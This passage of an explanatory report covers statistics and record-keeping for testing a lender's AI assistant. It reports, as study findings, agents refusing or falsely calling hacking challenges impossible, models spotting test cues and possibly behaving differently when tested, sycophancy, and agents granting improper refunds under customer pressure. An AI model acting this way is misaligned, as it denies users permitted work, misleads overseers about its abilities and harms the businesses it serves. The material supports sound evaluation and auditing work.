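Developers can also train models for consistency. Choi trained three small models to reword each question and check that their answer stayed the same. All three became more consistent and more accurate on general knowledge. On maths, Llama 3.1 8B became more consistent but its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 68.5%, while Mistral 7B became more accurate but less consistent.

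Hejabi and colleagues developed a training method that needs no answer key. It takes the answer a model gives to more than half of the wordings and trains the model to give that answer to all of them. Across 11 datasets, agreement rose by an average of 11.6% and the F1 score by 8.9%. The method works because an answer the model gives to most wordings is more likely to be correct. When the majority answer is wrong, the training teaches the model to repeat the mistake.

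Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should make consistency a general goal of training. Standard training judges one answer at a time, but some faults can be seen only by comparing answers. One is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever opinion a user expresses. A sycophantic model gives two users with opposite opinions opposite answers to the same factual question, though each answer may look reasonable by itself.

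One of their proposals adds a penalty for inconsistency to the usual training goal. If $\mathcal{L}$ measures how well a model does on individual answers, and $\phi$ is 0 for a consistent pair of answers and −1 for an inconsistent pair, training would aim to maximise

$$\mathcal{L} + \lambda \times (\text{average of } \phi)$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much consistency counts. The first part is necessary because, without it, a model could satisfy the second part by giving the same vague reply to everything.

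Pres and colleagues discuss several objections to training models for consistency. It might make models too rigid for tasks in which the context should change the answer. It could also reinforce bad behaviour, and they cite an experiment in which it made models more sycophantic. A model that behaves consistently across many situations might also develop a stable picture of itself, which could help it recognise tests and behave differently during them. They don't consider these objections decisive, since a consistent model should also be easier to audit, and they say they are not asking for perfect consistency.

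Their argument is strongest where people can say exactly what should stay the same, such as the answer to a factual question when the question is reworded. It is weaker where people disagree about which details are relevant, because the training would then teach the model one side's opinion.

The lender can't retrain a model it rents, but it can reduce the model's role. The assistant could extract the customer's income, dates and type of loan from the request, and ordinary software could apply the relief policy to them. Wordings that produced the same facts would then get the same recommendation. The testers would still have to check whether the assistant extracts the same facts from each wording.

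## How many tests are enough, and how certain is the result?

The lender's assistant passed its adversarial test because 9 of the 200 attacks (4.5%) succeeded and the plan allowed up to 5%. Another 200 attacks of the same kind might easily have produced 6 successes or 12, and with 12 the assistant would have failed. The lender therefore needs to know how far its measured rate could be from the true rate, which is the rate it would find with an unlimited number of such attacks.

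### A confidence interval for a pass rate

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one that chance alone produces. For a share $\hat p$ measured on $n$ independent cases, it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.045 \times 0.955}{200}} \approx 1.5 \text{ points}$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6% to 7.4%, which is 1.96 standard errors either side of 4.5%. If many testers repeated the test with new cases and calculated intervals this way, about 95% of those intervals should contain the true rate.

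This method relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which makes averages of large samples follow a bell curve. It is unreliable when samples are small or failures are rare. If none of the lender's 50 data leakage prompts causes a leak, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the lender could be certain that no leak will happen. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known true rates. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse.

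They recommend the Wilson interval, which is nearly as easy to calculate. With $z = 1.96$, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For the lender's attacks, this gives a range of 2.4% to 8.3%. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian method that treats every true rate as equally likely before the test and updates on the results. That method gives only about a 55% probability that the true rate is below 5%.

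The assistant met the plan's threshold, but the test is weak evidence that attacks succeed less than 5% of the time. If the lender wanted the whole Wilson interval to be below 5%, it could accept at most three successful attacks in 200. The plan should say which standard applies, because the second is much harder to meet.

### When no test fails

If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on early medical trials, finds the highest plausible rate by setting this chance to 5%:

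$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This approximation is called the rule of three. Zero failures in 300 tests is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1%. The lender's 50 prompts produced no leaks, which is compatible with a leak rate of up to about 6%.

Drug safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule applies to subgroups too. If only 30 of the 300 tests involved older customers, the failure rate for that group could still be nearly 10%.

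### How many prompts does it take to find a rare failure?

IMDA's Starter Kit says in a footnote that detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence would take roughly 10,000 prompts per risk category. The arithmetic doesn't support this. The chance of seeing at least one failure in 10,000 independent prompts is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx 63\%$$

To raise that chance to 99.99%, the number of prompts has to be

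$$n = \frac{\ln(0.0001)}{\ln(0.9999)} \approx 92{,}100$$

The footnote cites the main report of the Global AI Assurance Pilot. The figure appears there in a guest blog by Safeer Mohiuddin, a co-founder of the testing company Guardrails AI, with no explanation of how it was derived. It may come from the fact that ten thousand prompts would produce one such failure on average.

| Chance of seeing at least one failure | Prompts needed at a 0.01% failure rate |
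|---|---|
| 63% | 10,000 |
| 95% | 30,000 |
| 99% | 46,000 |
| 99.99% | 92,100 |

The correction strengthens both documents' point that sending huge numbers of ordinary prompts is an impractical way to find rare failures. Most testers in the pilot used a few hundred cases, according to AI Verify Foundation. With 300 cases, the chance of seeing a failure this rare is about 3%.

False alarms in grading make the task harder still. About nine of 92,100 replies would be real failures, but a grader with the lender's 2% false alarm rate would also flag about 1,800 good replies for staff to read.

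Mohiuddin recommends simulation testing instead, in which testers generate unusual situations where failures are more likely. It takes far fewer prompts to find problems this way. But the failure rate on deliberately difficult cases is not the rate ordinary customers will experience, so the lender can't use it in these formulas to predict how many customers will get a bad answer.

### Why reruns and rewordings add less than new questions

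Suppose the lender writes 100 questions, words each in ten ways and collects 1,000 answers. If the policy document behind a question is out of date, all ten answers to it will probably be wrong, and the lender will learn little from the tenth that it didn't know from the first.

The within-question correlation $\rho$ measures this. It is 0 if the answers to a question are no more alike than answers to different questions, and 1 if they always pass or fail together. With $m$ answers per question, statisticians divide the total by the design effect to get the effective sample size:

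$$\frac{1{,}000}{1 + (m-1)\rho} = \frac{1{,}000}{1 + 9 \times 0.5} = \frac{1{,}000}{5.5} \approx 182$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 answers carry about as much information as 182 independent ones. The margin of error around a 95% pass rate is about 3.2 percentage points, but a tester who treated the answers as independent would report 1.4. Adding more wordings of the same 100 questions hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would provide only as much information as 200 independent answers.

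MGSM, a multilingual maths benchmark, shows the effect. Its 2,500 questions are 250 questions in ten languages. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured a standard error of 0.86 points when treating the questions as independent and 1.62 points after grouping the ten versions of each question. By that measure, the 2,500 questions give about as much precision as 700 independent ones. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, allowing for the groups tripled the standard error.

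Miller's correction, the clustered standard error, adds up how far each answer's score $s_i$ is from the overall average $\bar s$ within each group $c$, and squares the totals:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_{i \in c} (s_i - \bar s)\Big)^2}$$

If the answers in a group tend to fail together, their deviations add up instead of cancelling out, and the standard error grows. When every question has the same number of answers, the lender can get almost the same result more simply by averaging the ten scores for each question and calculating an ordinary standard error from the 100 averages.

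Questions can also be related to each other. In the lender's first accuracy run, 18 of the 40 failures came from one leaflet about a discontinued card, so the card questions also formed a group.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much such groups matter. One experiment gave a small maths model 100 problems generated from templates, which are problems whose names and numbers change. The score typically varied by 2.7 points from one draw of problems to the next when each problem came from a different template, and by 9.2 points when all 100 came from ten templates. In the ten-template case, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true score only about half the time. Results on problems from the same template had a correlation of 0.74.

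In a second experiment, Qiu grouped programming tasks by the software project they came from. The correlation was only about 0.04, so grouping mattered much less. The lender therefore can't use a correlation from another test, but it can estimate one from the results of its assistant's previous version.

Such an estimate is most useful when there are few groups. Clustered standard errors and similar methods estimate how much groups differ from the data on the groups in the test, and two or three groups provide very little information. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered standard errors were also unreliable for small tests.

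Rerunning identical questions does reduce the part of the uncertainty that comes from random variation in the answers. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions. Compared with asking each question once, asking twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. No number of reruns can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

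Miller also warns against lowering the temperature just to make test scores steadier. Doing so changes the behaviour being tested. It can also increase the uncertainty, because the model may then always get right the questions it used to get right 60% of the time, and always get wrong those it used to get right 40% of the time.

### Comparing two versions

When two versions of an assistant answer the same questions, Miller recommends comparing them question by question. Suppose the lender tests its current assistant and a new version on the same 200 questions, once each.

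| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Current version right** | 182 | 2 |
| **Current version wrong** | 10 | 6 |

The current version scores 92% and the new one 96%. If the lender treated these as results from two unrelated tests, it would combine the two standard errors:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.92 \times 0.08}{200} + \frac{0.96 \times 0.04}{200}} \approx 2.4 \text{ points}$$

The interval for the improvement would then run from −0.6 to 8.6 points, which includes no improvement at all.

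In a paired comparison, each question gets +1 if only the new version is right, −1 if only the current one is, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The standard error of the average of these 200 numbers is 1.7 points, so the interval is 0.6 to 7.4 points, which excludes zero. As in the bias test with customers' names, pairing gives a clearer result from the same data, and it only requires keeping the result for each question.

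Before running a comparison, the lender can calculate how large a difference the test is likely to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of questions is

$$n \approx \frac{7.85 \times \text{variance of the paired differences}}{\delta^2}$$

In Miller's example, detecting a three-point difference with a variance of 1/9 requires about 969 questions. The lender's two versions disagree on only 6% of questions, so the variance is lower, about 0.06. Even so, with 200 questions, the lender has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about five points or more.

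A test can therefore find no significant difference because it is too small. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) compared models on yes-or-no questions about 200 research papers and found no evidence that four of them differed from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. That result doesn't establish that they are equally good. A lender that wants to show a cheaper model is no worse should decide in advance what loss it could tolerate, perhaps two points, and check that even the worst value in the interval is better than that.

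### False alarms across many subgroups

IMDA recommends breaking results down by topic and by group of people. Each extra comparison is another chance to find a difference that isn't there. If the lender makes 20 independent comparisons between subgroups that are all treated alike, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it also misses more real differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and aims to keep the average share of false alarms among the flagged results below 5%. It uses p-values. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference.

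Suppose the lender tests ten subgroups. The five smallest p-values are in the table, and the other five are above 0.05. The Benjamini–Hochberg limit for the $k$th smallest of ten is $0.05 \times k/10$.

| Rank | p-value | No correction (0.05) | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Bonferroni limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | flagged | 0.005: flagged | 0.005: flagged |
| 2 | 0.008 | flagged | 0.010: flagged | 0.005: not flagged |
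| 3 | 0.012 | flagged | 0.015: flagged | 0.005: not flagged |
| 4 | 0.030 | flagged | 0.020: not flagged | 0.005: not flagged |
| 5 | 0.041 | flagged | 0.025: not flagged | 0.005: not flagged |

Testers can also reduce the problem by choosing their main comparisons beforehand. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), a study of safety benchmarks, applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to its main tests and labelled the others exploratory.

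For the lender, missing real discrimination would be worse than investigating a false alarm, so it could use the uncorrected results to choose which subgroups to test again with new cases. It doesn't need a correction for failures where a single case is enough to stop the release, such as a refusal that cites a customer's ethnicity, because one case shows that the assistant can do this.

### NIST AI 800-3 and two meanings of accuracy

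The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026) distinguishes between two kinds of accuracy that a tester might want to know. Benchmark accuracy is how well a system does on the exact questions in the test, and generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the whole population of similar questions.

The two have nearly the same estimate but different uncertainty. Suppose the lender runs each of its 200 questions five times. Its assistant always gets 180 of them right and gets the other 20 right half the time, so its average is 95%.

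| What the lender wants to know | Source of uncertainty | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on these 200 questions | Random variation in the answers | ±1.0 point |
| Accuracy on all such questions | Variation in the answers and choice of questions | ±2.3 points |

The lender needs the second figure because its customers will ask questions that aren't in the test. IMDA suggests calculating confidence intervals across several runs of a test. If every run uses the same questions, the interval reflects only the first kind of uncertainty and can be very narrow even when the questions are few or badly chosen.

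NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, adds that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. In that case, one model is better on the benchmark's questions, but the evidence is too weak to expect the same on new ones.

Keller and colleagues propose estimating generalised accuracy with a generalised linear mixed model (GLMM), a method that is common in other fields but that few AI evaluators use. In a simple version, the chance $p_{ij}$ that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is given by

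$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \theta_i + b_j, \qquad b_j \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $b_j$ is how easy the question is. The left side converts a probability, which must be between 0 and 1, into a number that can take any value. The software estimates each model's ability and the spread of question difficulty, $\sigma$. It can then calculate the average accuracy over all the questions that such a spread would produce, including those not in the test.

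Keller and colleagues tried this on simulated data and on results from 22 leading models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). The GLMM's estimates of generalised accuracy were similar to those from simpler methods, often with narrower intervals. On GPQA-Diamond, taking a simple average and dividing the standard deviation by $\sqrt n$ gave the widest intervals. Averaging several runs of each question narrowed them, and the GLMM narrowed them further. For benchmark accuracy, the simple calculation gave intervals that were much too wide, because it included uncertainty about the choice of questions.

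The GLMM also provides information about the benchmarks that an average does not. Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were the hardest for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. The models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about simple tables and one about logical arguments. On the tables task, their answers were more consistent on each question, but their performance varied more from one question to another.

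The narrower intervals depend on assumptions. The simple version above assumes that question difficulty follows a bell curve, that a question that is hard for one model is equally hard for the others, and that answers are independent once the model and question are fixed. A few questions that depend on the same faulty document would violate the last assumption. NIST says that GLMMs offer some ways to check their assumptions.

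Neither a GLMM nor a simple average can fix a badly chosen set of questions. Generalised accuracy is meaningful only if the questions resemble a random sample from the wider population, and Bean and colleagues found that few benchmarks use any random sampling. For the lender's single assistant, averaging the runs of each question is probably enough. A GLMM is more useful when the lender compares several models or wants to separate the effects of question, wording and language.

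### Are 30 to 50 prompts enough?

IMDA's rule of thumb is 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. The table shows what tests of these sizes can establish if the prompts are independent.

| Prompts | Wilson interval if 90% pass | Highest plausible failure rate if none fail | Chance of missing a fault that affects 1% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 74% to 97% | 9.5% | 74% |
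| 50 | 79% to 96% | 5.8% | 61% |
| 100 | 83% to 94% | 3.0% | 37% |
| 200 | 85% to 93% | 1.5% | 13% |

Thirty prompts are enough to discover that an assistant often gets a topic wrong, but far too few to show that it meets a 95% threshold, even if it passes all 30.

IMDA offers these numbers as minimums for covering a topic and says there is no "magic number". It also wants test sets small enough for people to review. The advice is reasonable for those purposes, but following it doesn't guarantee a precise result.

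The number of questions the lender needs depends on how far the assistant's true pass rate is from the 95% threshold. If the true rate is 99%, about 160 independent questions give roughly an 80% chance that the whole interval will be above 95%. If the true rate is 97%, the lender needs about 800 for the same chance. Improving the assistant may therefore take less work than writing more than 600 extra questions to show that it narrowly passes.

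## What should be recorded, and how does a record stay usable and trustworthy?

The calculations in the previous section require the result of every run. If the lender records only that "96% of answers passed", nobody can compare two versions question by question, group the answers that relied on the same document, or check whether the grader was right.

In its July 2026 guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to keep full logs as well as summary scores. The logs should cover both the model answering the questions and the model grader assessing the answers.

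### The contents of a complete record

| Part of the record | What a later reader can check with it |
|---|---|
| Every input and output, including retrieved documents | Whether an answer was really wrong, and which component caused the error |
| The grader's version, instructions and output | Whether the grader judged the answer correctly |
| Model version, provider, and whether safeguards were on | Whether the result applies to the system now in use |
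| Temperature, reasoning effort and other settings | Whether two runs are comparable |
| System prompt and prompt templates | What instructions the model had |
| Version of the application and of the test code | Whether a known bug affected the run |
| Date and time | Which policy was in force |
| Purpose of the run: debugging, adjustment or final test | Whether developers had already tuned the system on these questions |
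| Discarded runs and settings, with reasons | Whether the reported run was the best of many |
| Thresholds and every change to them | Whether someone relaxed a threshold to get a pass |
| Name of the approver, and the results they saw | Who accepted the remaining failures |

The Network's guidance covers how to run tests but not how to decide on a release, so the lender has to add its own thresholds and approval. The guidance also suggests numbering each version of a test, such as 1.2.0. The first number changes when the design changes significantly, the second when testers add or adjust something, and the third when they fix a bug. A reader would then know not to compare a score from version 1.2.0 with one from version 2.0.0.

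Published results rarely come with this much information. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined more than 100,000 public results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the public data lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outside evaluator both reported the same thing, the outside evaluators filled in 16.6% of these fields and the developers none. Some evaluators may keep better records privately.

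Without such details, a score can be impossible to interpret. For example, LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model, has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same knowledge test because the testing software differed (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026, *Every Eval Ever*).

### A sample record, and a complaint a year later

Suppose that in November 2026 the lender's testers run the four wordings of "How long can I pause my loan payments?" from the consistency test. A shortened record of that set follows, with one of its twenty runs shown in detail.

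| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test item | L-031: four wordings, five runs each |
| Correct answer | Three months (loan policy of 1 October 2026) |
| Run | 9 November 2026, 10:14 UTC; final test |
| Application | Version 1.0; system prompt 12; policy documents of 2 November |
| Model | Name and dated version, hosting company, default temperature |
| Grader | Name and dated version, grading instructions 3 |
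| Correct answers by wording | 5, 5, 4 and 1 out of 5 |
| Wording 4, run 2: question | "What is the maximum payment holiday on a loan?" |
| Wording 4, run 2: retrieved text | Mortgage policy, section 7 |
| Wording 4, run 2: reply | "You can take a payment holiday of up to six months." |
| Wording 4, run 2: grade | Fail: the limit for loans is three months |
| Action | 11 November: staff added "payment holiday" to the loan policy |
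| Repeat test | 12 November, version 1.1: 20 of 20 correct |
| Approval | 20 November, version 1.1, head of customer lending |

In November 2027, a customer complains that the assistant told her in August she could take a six-month payment holiday on her loan, but the lender charged her a late fee after three months.

The evaluation record can't show what the assistant told her. Twenty correct answers out of twenty are compatible with an error rate of up to 14%, so even a perfect test wouldn't prove her wrong. The lender needs the log of her conversation, which it stores separately. That log confirms her account and shows that she was using version 1.4.

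The lender then looks up "payment holiday" in the evaluation record and finds that the testers saw the same error a year earlier, traced it to the search step and fixed it. Comparing the documents in versions 1.1 and 1.4 shows that someone replaced the loan policy in June 2027 with a file that doesn't contain the added phrase. Nobody reran item L-031 after that change.

The lender can now restore the phrase, refund the fee and look for other customers who have asked about payment holidays since June. But its records also show that it knew about this fault and didn't repeat the test after changing the documents. An organisation in that position has a reason to alter its records, so an outsider will want proof that it hasn't.

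### What logs reveal that scores hide

Log analysis is the systematic study of a test's inputs, intermediate steps and outputs. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, set out a method developed by staff of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and other organisations:

1. Decide what the analysis is for.
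2. Organise the logs, removing incomplete runs and personal information.
3. Read some of them.
4. Turn the general question into specific signs to look for.
5. Build a scanner, which is a rule or a language model that searches the logs for those signs.
6. Check the scanner against human labels.
7. Use the results.

Nobody can read every log, so they suggest reading a mix of passes and failures, items whose results varied between runs, items that scored close to the threshold, and successes that took suspiciously few steps.

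Their example comes from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. They had AI agents attempt each challenge ten times, and the scores were unexpectedly low. When the researchers read some of the logs, they found that agents had called a necessary step "too dangerous" or had stopped halfway, so the low scores were partly due to unwillingness rather than inability.

They first searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", but this missed refusals worded differently. They then had a language model sort each log into one of four categories, from no refusal to a complete refusal. On 400 samples, it identified refusals almost perfectly (an F1 score of 0.998) and chose the right category 99% of the time. Some agents gave up and claimed the challenge was impossible, so the researchers widened one of the categories to include these cases.

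The revised scanner was checked against the same labelled samples used to refine it, so its accuracy on new logs is less certain. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking a scanner on samples that played no part in refining it.

Logs can also reveal faults in the test itself. In one benchmark of harmful requests, error messages contained the folder name "benchmark", which showed the model that it was being tested. On the HCAST benchmark, a scoring bug understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%.

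Kirgis and colleagues studied the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, using logs from 13 models. They began with tasks that nearly every agent failed, or that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. They then used two language models to review the logs of failed runs against the airline's policy and the answer key and judge whether the agent had really made a mistake. The researchers also checked each task themselves.

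They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine conflicted with the airline's written policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Without these tasks, the average pass^5 (success on all five tries) rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies an average of 1.6% on the faulty tasks. The language models checked only failed runs, so they couldn't find answer keys that let a wrong action pass. The 40.0% may therefore be too high.

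The language models were useful for finding tasks that might be faulty, but not for making the final decision about them. GPT-5 flagged 23 of the 25 faulty tasks, along with 12 that the researchers considered sound. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 24 of the faulty tasks and 9 that the researchers considered sound. An earlier list by a team at Amazon included 20 of the 25.

Thirteen of the remaining tasks tell the simulated customer to press for something the policy forbids. Kirgis and colleagues counted how often each agent granted the request. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Both models are old, but the lender would want the same comparison before choosing between two assistants with equal scores.

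Kirgis and colleagues argue that better benchmarks don't remove the need to analyse logs, because designers can't foresee every shortcut a capable agent will find. They also consider the objection that long logs require model graders, which have known faults, and cost money that could pay for more tests. They answer that recognising one behaviour in a finished log is much easier than doing the task, and that reading a few logs closely is worth more than additional runs. This is convincing for the lender, whose logs are short, as long as staff check what the scanner flags.

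### Inspect logs and shared formats

Inspect is AISI's free software for running evaluations. It writes a log for each task, even if the run fails or the user interrupts it. UK AISI's *Log Files* lists the contents, which include these fields:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| `status` | Whether the run started, succeeded or ended in an error |
| `eval` | The task, the model and the time of creation |
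| `plan` | The steps and generation settings |
| `results` | Overall scores |
| `stats` | The number of tokens that went in and out |
| `samples` | Each item's input, output, target answer and score |
| `log_updates` | Later changes to labels and other metadata, with the author and reason |

Inspect's default `.eval` file is compressed to about an eighth the size of the alternative, a `.json` text file. Inspect can convert between the two, and the lender might archive the text version because other software will probably still read it in many years. By default, Inspect keeps the raw requests to the model's provider only for the first few calls and for errors, so the lender should turn on full logging for its final tests.

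If a tester corrects a grade using Inspect's editing function, the log keeps the original grade and records who changed it and why. This helps honest testers explain their corrections, but it doesn't stop anyone from changing the file by other means.

Other tools can read Inspect's logs. Transluce's guide *Inspect* explains how to import them into Docent, the analysis software that Kirgis and colleagues used. But HELM and other testing programs use their own formats, and Batzner and colleagues counted 31 across the field.

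The Every Eval Ever project offers a common format for test records. Each record lists who ran the test, which model they tested, how they accessed it, the settings and the results. An optional second file holds the individual questions and answers. The format also records whether a higher score is better, because 0.31 could be good on a toxicity test but poor on a programming test. Free converters translate logs from Inspect, HELM and lm-eval-harness into the format.

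Nobody can change a record once the project has accepted it. Contributors fix mistakes by adding a correction or retraction, so readers can see both versions. If two evaluators get different scores, as with LLaMA 65B, the project keeps both scores and the settings used for each.

According to the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*, the project started in February 2026. Evaluators can link its records to a model's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The Evaluation Cards by Reuel and colleagues combine these records with descriptions of the benchmarks and models. The cards include warnings about missing settings and conflicting results, and have separate views for researchers and policymakers.

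Both projects accept incomplete records. This brings in far more results than a strict standard would, but it also lets evaluators keep leaving out the temperature. Every Eval Ever is designed for comparing models, so the lender would have to add its own fields for thresholds and approvals.

### How hashes and timestamps expose changes

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters. Changing a single letter in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to create another file with the same hash.

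To protect a series of records, testers can include each record's hash in the calculation of the next one. If $r_i$ is record $i$, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining two pieces of text, then

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i)$$

The hashes in this example are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Record | Text that goes into the hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1: pass | Run 1 | 7c1e |
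| Run 2: fail | 7c1e and run 2 | a930 |
| Run 3: pass | a930 and run 3 | 04bd |

Suppose an employee changes run 2 from a fail to a pass. Its hash is no longer a930, so anyone who repeats the calculation will notice. If the employee also replaces a930 with the new hash, the hash of run 3 will be wrong, and so on to the end of the chain.

An employee who controls the whole file can recalculate every hash after the change. *CLQT* (2026), a test of AI agents that manage investment portfolios, uses a chain like this and acknowledges that the chain offers no protection if someone replaces all the records. The lender therefore has to give the last hash to somebody outside the organisation.

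A digital signature is not enough for this purpose. The signer signs the file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether it has changed since. But the lender holds its own secret key, so it could rewrite the record and sign it again.

An independent timestamp solves the problem. The lender sends the final hash to an outside service, which adds the date and signs the result without seeing the record. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a design for checking AI assessments of grant applications, calls for a trusted authority to issue the timestamp before any dispute arises. With a timestamp from 20 November 2026, the lender can show that the record existed in that form a year before the customer complained.

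The same design recommends a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one hash is left. To check one record out of 1,000, a reader needs that record and about ten hashes, but none of the other 999 records. The lender could use this to prove to an ombudsman that the record of L-031 is genuine without handing over the rest of its test set.

Hashes can also link a published number to its evidence. In *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026), a paper on testing computer hardware, each reported figure comes with the hashes of the measurement and the check behind it. A reader can verify everything offline from one archive.

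Evaluation tools do not always include such protections. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), a proposed standard for testing AI agents, states that its current reports are unsigned and that anyone who handles them could edit them. Hashes and signatures are planned.

### What an unbroken chain cannot show

A valid chain and timestamp show only that nobody has changed the records since a certain date. The records could have been false from the start, or the tests could have been badly designed.

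Hashes also can't reveal tests that nobody logged. The lender could run its final test five times with logging switched off, then log the sixth run because it passed, and every hash would be correct. It could also delete the last few records of a chain. The remaining hashes would still match, and the deletion would show only if an outsider held a hash from one of the deleted records.

Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, give a good example of how to make omissions harder. They fixed their thresholds and the number of requests in advance. Their software logged an entry before and after each request, so a request without a reply would leave a trace, and a counter included retries and failed connections. They disclosed every abandoned run and, at the end, sealed a list of the files' hashes.

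An auditor could compare the number of requests in the lender's log with the number on the model provider's invoices. Many more requests on the invoices wouldn't prove misconduct, since developers send many while building the assistant, but the lender should be able to explain the difference.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running a benchmark inside a protected area of a chip. The chip certifies the result together with hashes of the model and the test code, and the model and code themselves can stay secret. This is strong evidence of which model produced the score, but an organisation could still run the test several times and publish the best result.

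### Repeating a test when the model has changed or gone

By the time of the complaint, the provider may have retired the model the lender tested. If the lender kept the individual answers, it can still do much of what a later reader might ask for.

| Later check | What it requires | Possible without the old model? |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculate a score or its margin of error | The grade for each run | Yes |
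| Regrade the answers with a better grader | Questions, answers and grading notes | Yes |
| Trace the cause of a wrong answer | Retrieved documents, prompts and settings | Usually |
| Run the same question again | The original model | No |
| Try a new wording | The original model | No |

Inspect can export the settings of an old run to a file and start a new run from that file, but that doesn't help if the model is no longer available. A lender that runs a downloadable model can archive the model and its software.

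Even when the model is still available, an identical request may get a different answer. Zhu and Zhang asked a hosted model to rank ten candidates and repeated 100 such requests at least 24 hours later. The text of each request and all the information they had recorded about the model were unchanged, but only 78 of the 100 rankings were exactly the same.

The size of the problem depends on how strictly one measures it. The top choice was the same in 95 of the 100 rankings, and 98.6% of all pairs of candidates were in the same order. In a follow-up, typical agreement was about 80% whether the repeats were on the same day or on different days, so the overnight wait didn't cause the differences. Typical agreement ranged from 74% to 88% across four providers, and none of the information they supplied with each reply predicted how stable it would be.

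Zhu and Zhang also ran a model themselves on software similar to Thinking Machines Lab's, with less encouraging results. The software helped only when the server was handling few requests, and disagreement rose more than eightfold when many arrived at once. Their tasks included many near-ties, which make small variations more visible, so answers to a simple question about a time limit should be more stable.

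The stored reply is much better evidence of what the customer was told than a rerun of her question. If the lender reran the question in 2027 and got "three months", that wouldn't prove she had received the same answer.

### Personal data, hazardous prompts and test questions

Storage is the smallest burden of keeping records. Inspect's logs can reach several gigabytes, but its newer compression often shrinks them to about a tenth of the size.

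The lender took some of its test questions from real customers' messages. To protect those customers' privacy, it should remove names and account numbers before running the test, so that they don't end up in the logs. It can keep the names in its bias test because it invented them.

A customer may be entitled to have her data deleted, but the law may also require the lender to keep some records for a fixed period. Deleting her message would break a chain built from the full text. The lender can avoid this by storing messages separately and chaining only their hashes. Someone could still recover a short deleted message by guessing its text and checking whether the hash matches. To prevent this, the lender should add a random string to each message before hashing it and delete that string along with the message.

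Even the size of a record can reveal something about its contents. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) notes that a large entry in a medical log may correspond to a scan or a long clinical note, so it proposes making every entry in the tamper-evident log the same size.

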